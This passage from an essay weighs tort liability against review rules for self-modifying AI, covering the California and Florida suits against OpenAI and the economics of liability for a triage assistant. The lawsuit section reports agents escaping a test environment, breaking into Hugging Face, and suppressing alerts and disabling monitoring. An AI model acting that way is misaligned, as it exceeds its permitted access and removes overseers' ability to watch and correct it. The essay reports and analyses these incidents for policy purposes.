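Even a successful claim would do little for the injured woman, because shareholders bring these cases on the company's behalf and any damages normally go to the company. Because shareholders must prove bad faith, a board that wants to limit its exposure also has some reason not to ask for advice, although asking nothing at all risks the first kind of failure. Stanford Law School notes that directors who ignored their lawyers' advice about California's reporting law for advanced AI would have a bad-faith problem, while directors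 who never received the advice would have only a governance problem.

### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

Public authorities have begun to sue over AI systems that acted without permission. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over incidents that include its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the two main legal claims are unfair business practices and public nuisance.

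California alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The state says company officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and it accuses OpenAI of withholding details from investigators. It wants the court to return money that people and organisations lost, impose penalties of $2,500 per violation, and order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them.

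OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. It added that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

In these accounts, the state's claims in the case are about agents that escaped a test environment and about what OpenAI told the public, not about agents that changed their own instructions, memory or weights. According to Boone, Bonta also cites a disclosure by OpenAI that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which is the closest the case comes to self-modification.

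The case still bears on Matthias's argument. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". California argues that OpenAI knew what its models were like and chose the conditions in which they ran, not that it should have predicted this particular break-in. If a court accepts that reasoning, the owner of a self-modifying system could find it harder to argue in its defence that nobody foresaw a specific change.

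Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The state alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The claims include negligence and strict liability, which does not depend on fault, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The suit concerns the release of a product rather than changes the product made to itself, but a ruling on strict liability for a chatbot could also affect makers of self-modifying systems.

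### Could liability replace rules on review?

If makers had to pay for all the harm their systems cause, perhaps nobody would need to tell them how to review changes, since they know their systems better than a legislator does. They could test 8,000 notes with software, send the clinical rules to a physician, and skip reviews that achieve nothing. Under strict liability, a signature from someone who had not read the draft would not excuse them, so they would gain little from getting one. This is a good argument, particularly since nobody has found a precise definition of a material change that suits every system.

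In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell argues that liability has the advantage over regulation when companies know more than regulators about the risks. He gives regulation the advantage when companies could not pay for the harm they cause or would often escape a lawsuit.

The second problem is serious for the triage assistant. Suppose the nightly program adopts one dangerous rule a year, which lasts forty days and injures one patient at a cost of €500,000. A physician's reviews would cost €30,000 a year and catch half of such rules, so they would prevent €250,000 of harm a year on average. A company that paid for all the harm would gladly buy the reviews. A company that expects to pay only a share *q* of it saves money only if

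q > 30,000 / 250,000 = 0.12

or 12%. The real share could easily be lower. Localio and colleagues (1991) compared patients' records with legal claims in New York and found that only about 1.5% of negligent injuries in hospitals led to a malpractice claim. Their data are from the 1980s, and the EU's disclosure rules should make claims easier to win. But a patient has to suspect something before she can ask for evidence, and the woman whom the assistant told to wait had no way of knowing that its instructions had changed that morning.

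Even a company that bears the loss itself may neglect simple precautions. Knight Capital had no written procedure for a second check, and in 2012 it lost more of its own money than most lawsuits could cost a firm. The case shows that the risk of a large loss does not always lead managers to notice a small gap, though one firm's mistake does not prove that incentives fail in general.

Some makers could not pay compensation. A small company whose assistant injured patients in forty hospitals might go bankrupt before most of the patients won their cases. The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for these victims but does not require them to. Compulsory insurance could help, and an insurer might demand evidence of testing and rollback before covering a system that rewrites itself. The insurer would then be setting rules on review in place of the regulator.

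Liability also works better when safety requirements are mandatory. A claimant can use a breach of them to establish a presumption of defect, so removing them would make claims harder to win. Records matter most, because a court cannot trace an injury to a rule the system no longer contains unless someone kept a copy. A duty to keep copies is useful only if it applies before the injury.

European politicians have been debating the reverse question, whether regulation makes further liability rules unnecessary. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules in a parliamentary debate in October 2026, and that the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a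 full rulebook. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, writes that harm during testing, before a product reaches the market, is one of the issues behind the renewed debate.

Kokalari's position would be stronger if all the rules were in force. Today, a triage assistant in Austria could rewrite its clinical instructions before the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply to its provider and before Austria has adopted the new liability rules. Liability could reasonably replace detailed rules on review where mistakes are frequent, visible and easy to correct. But when a system changes who counts as urgent, the injuries are permanent and most patients would never learn that they had a claim, so the prospect of a lawsuit is a poor substitute for having someone review the new instructions first.
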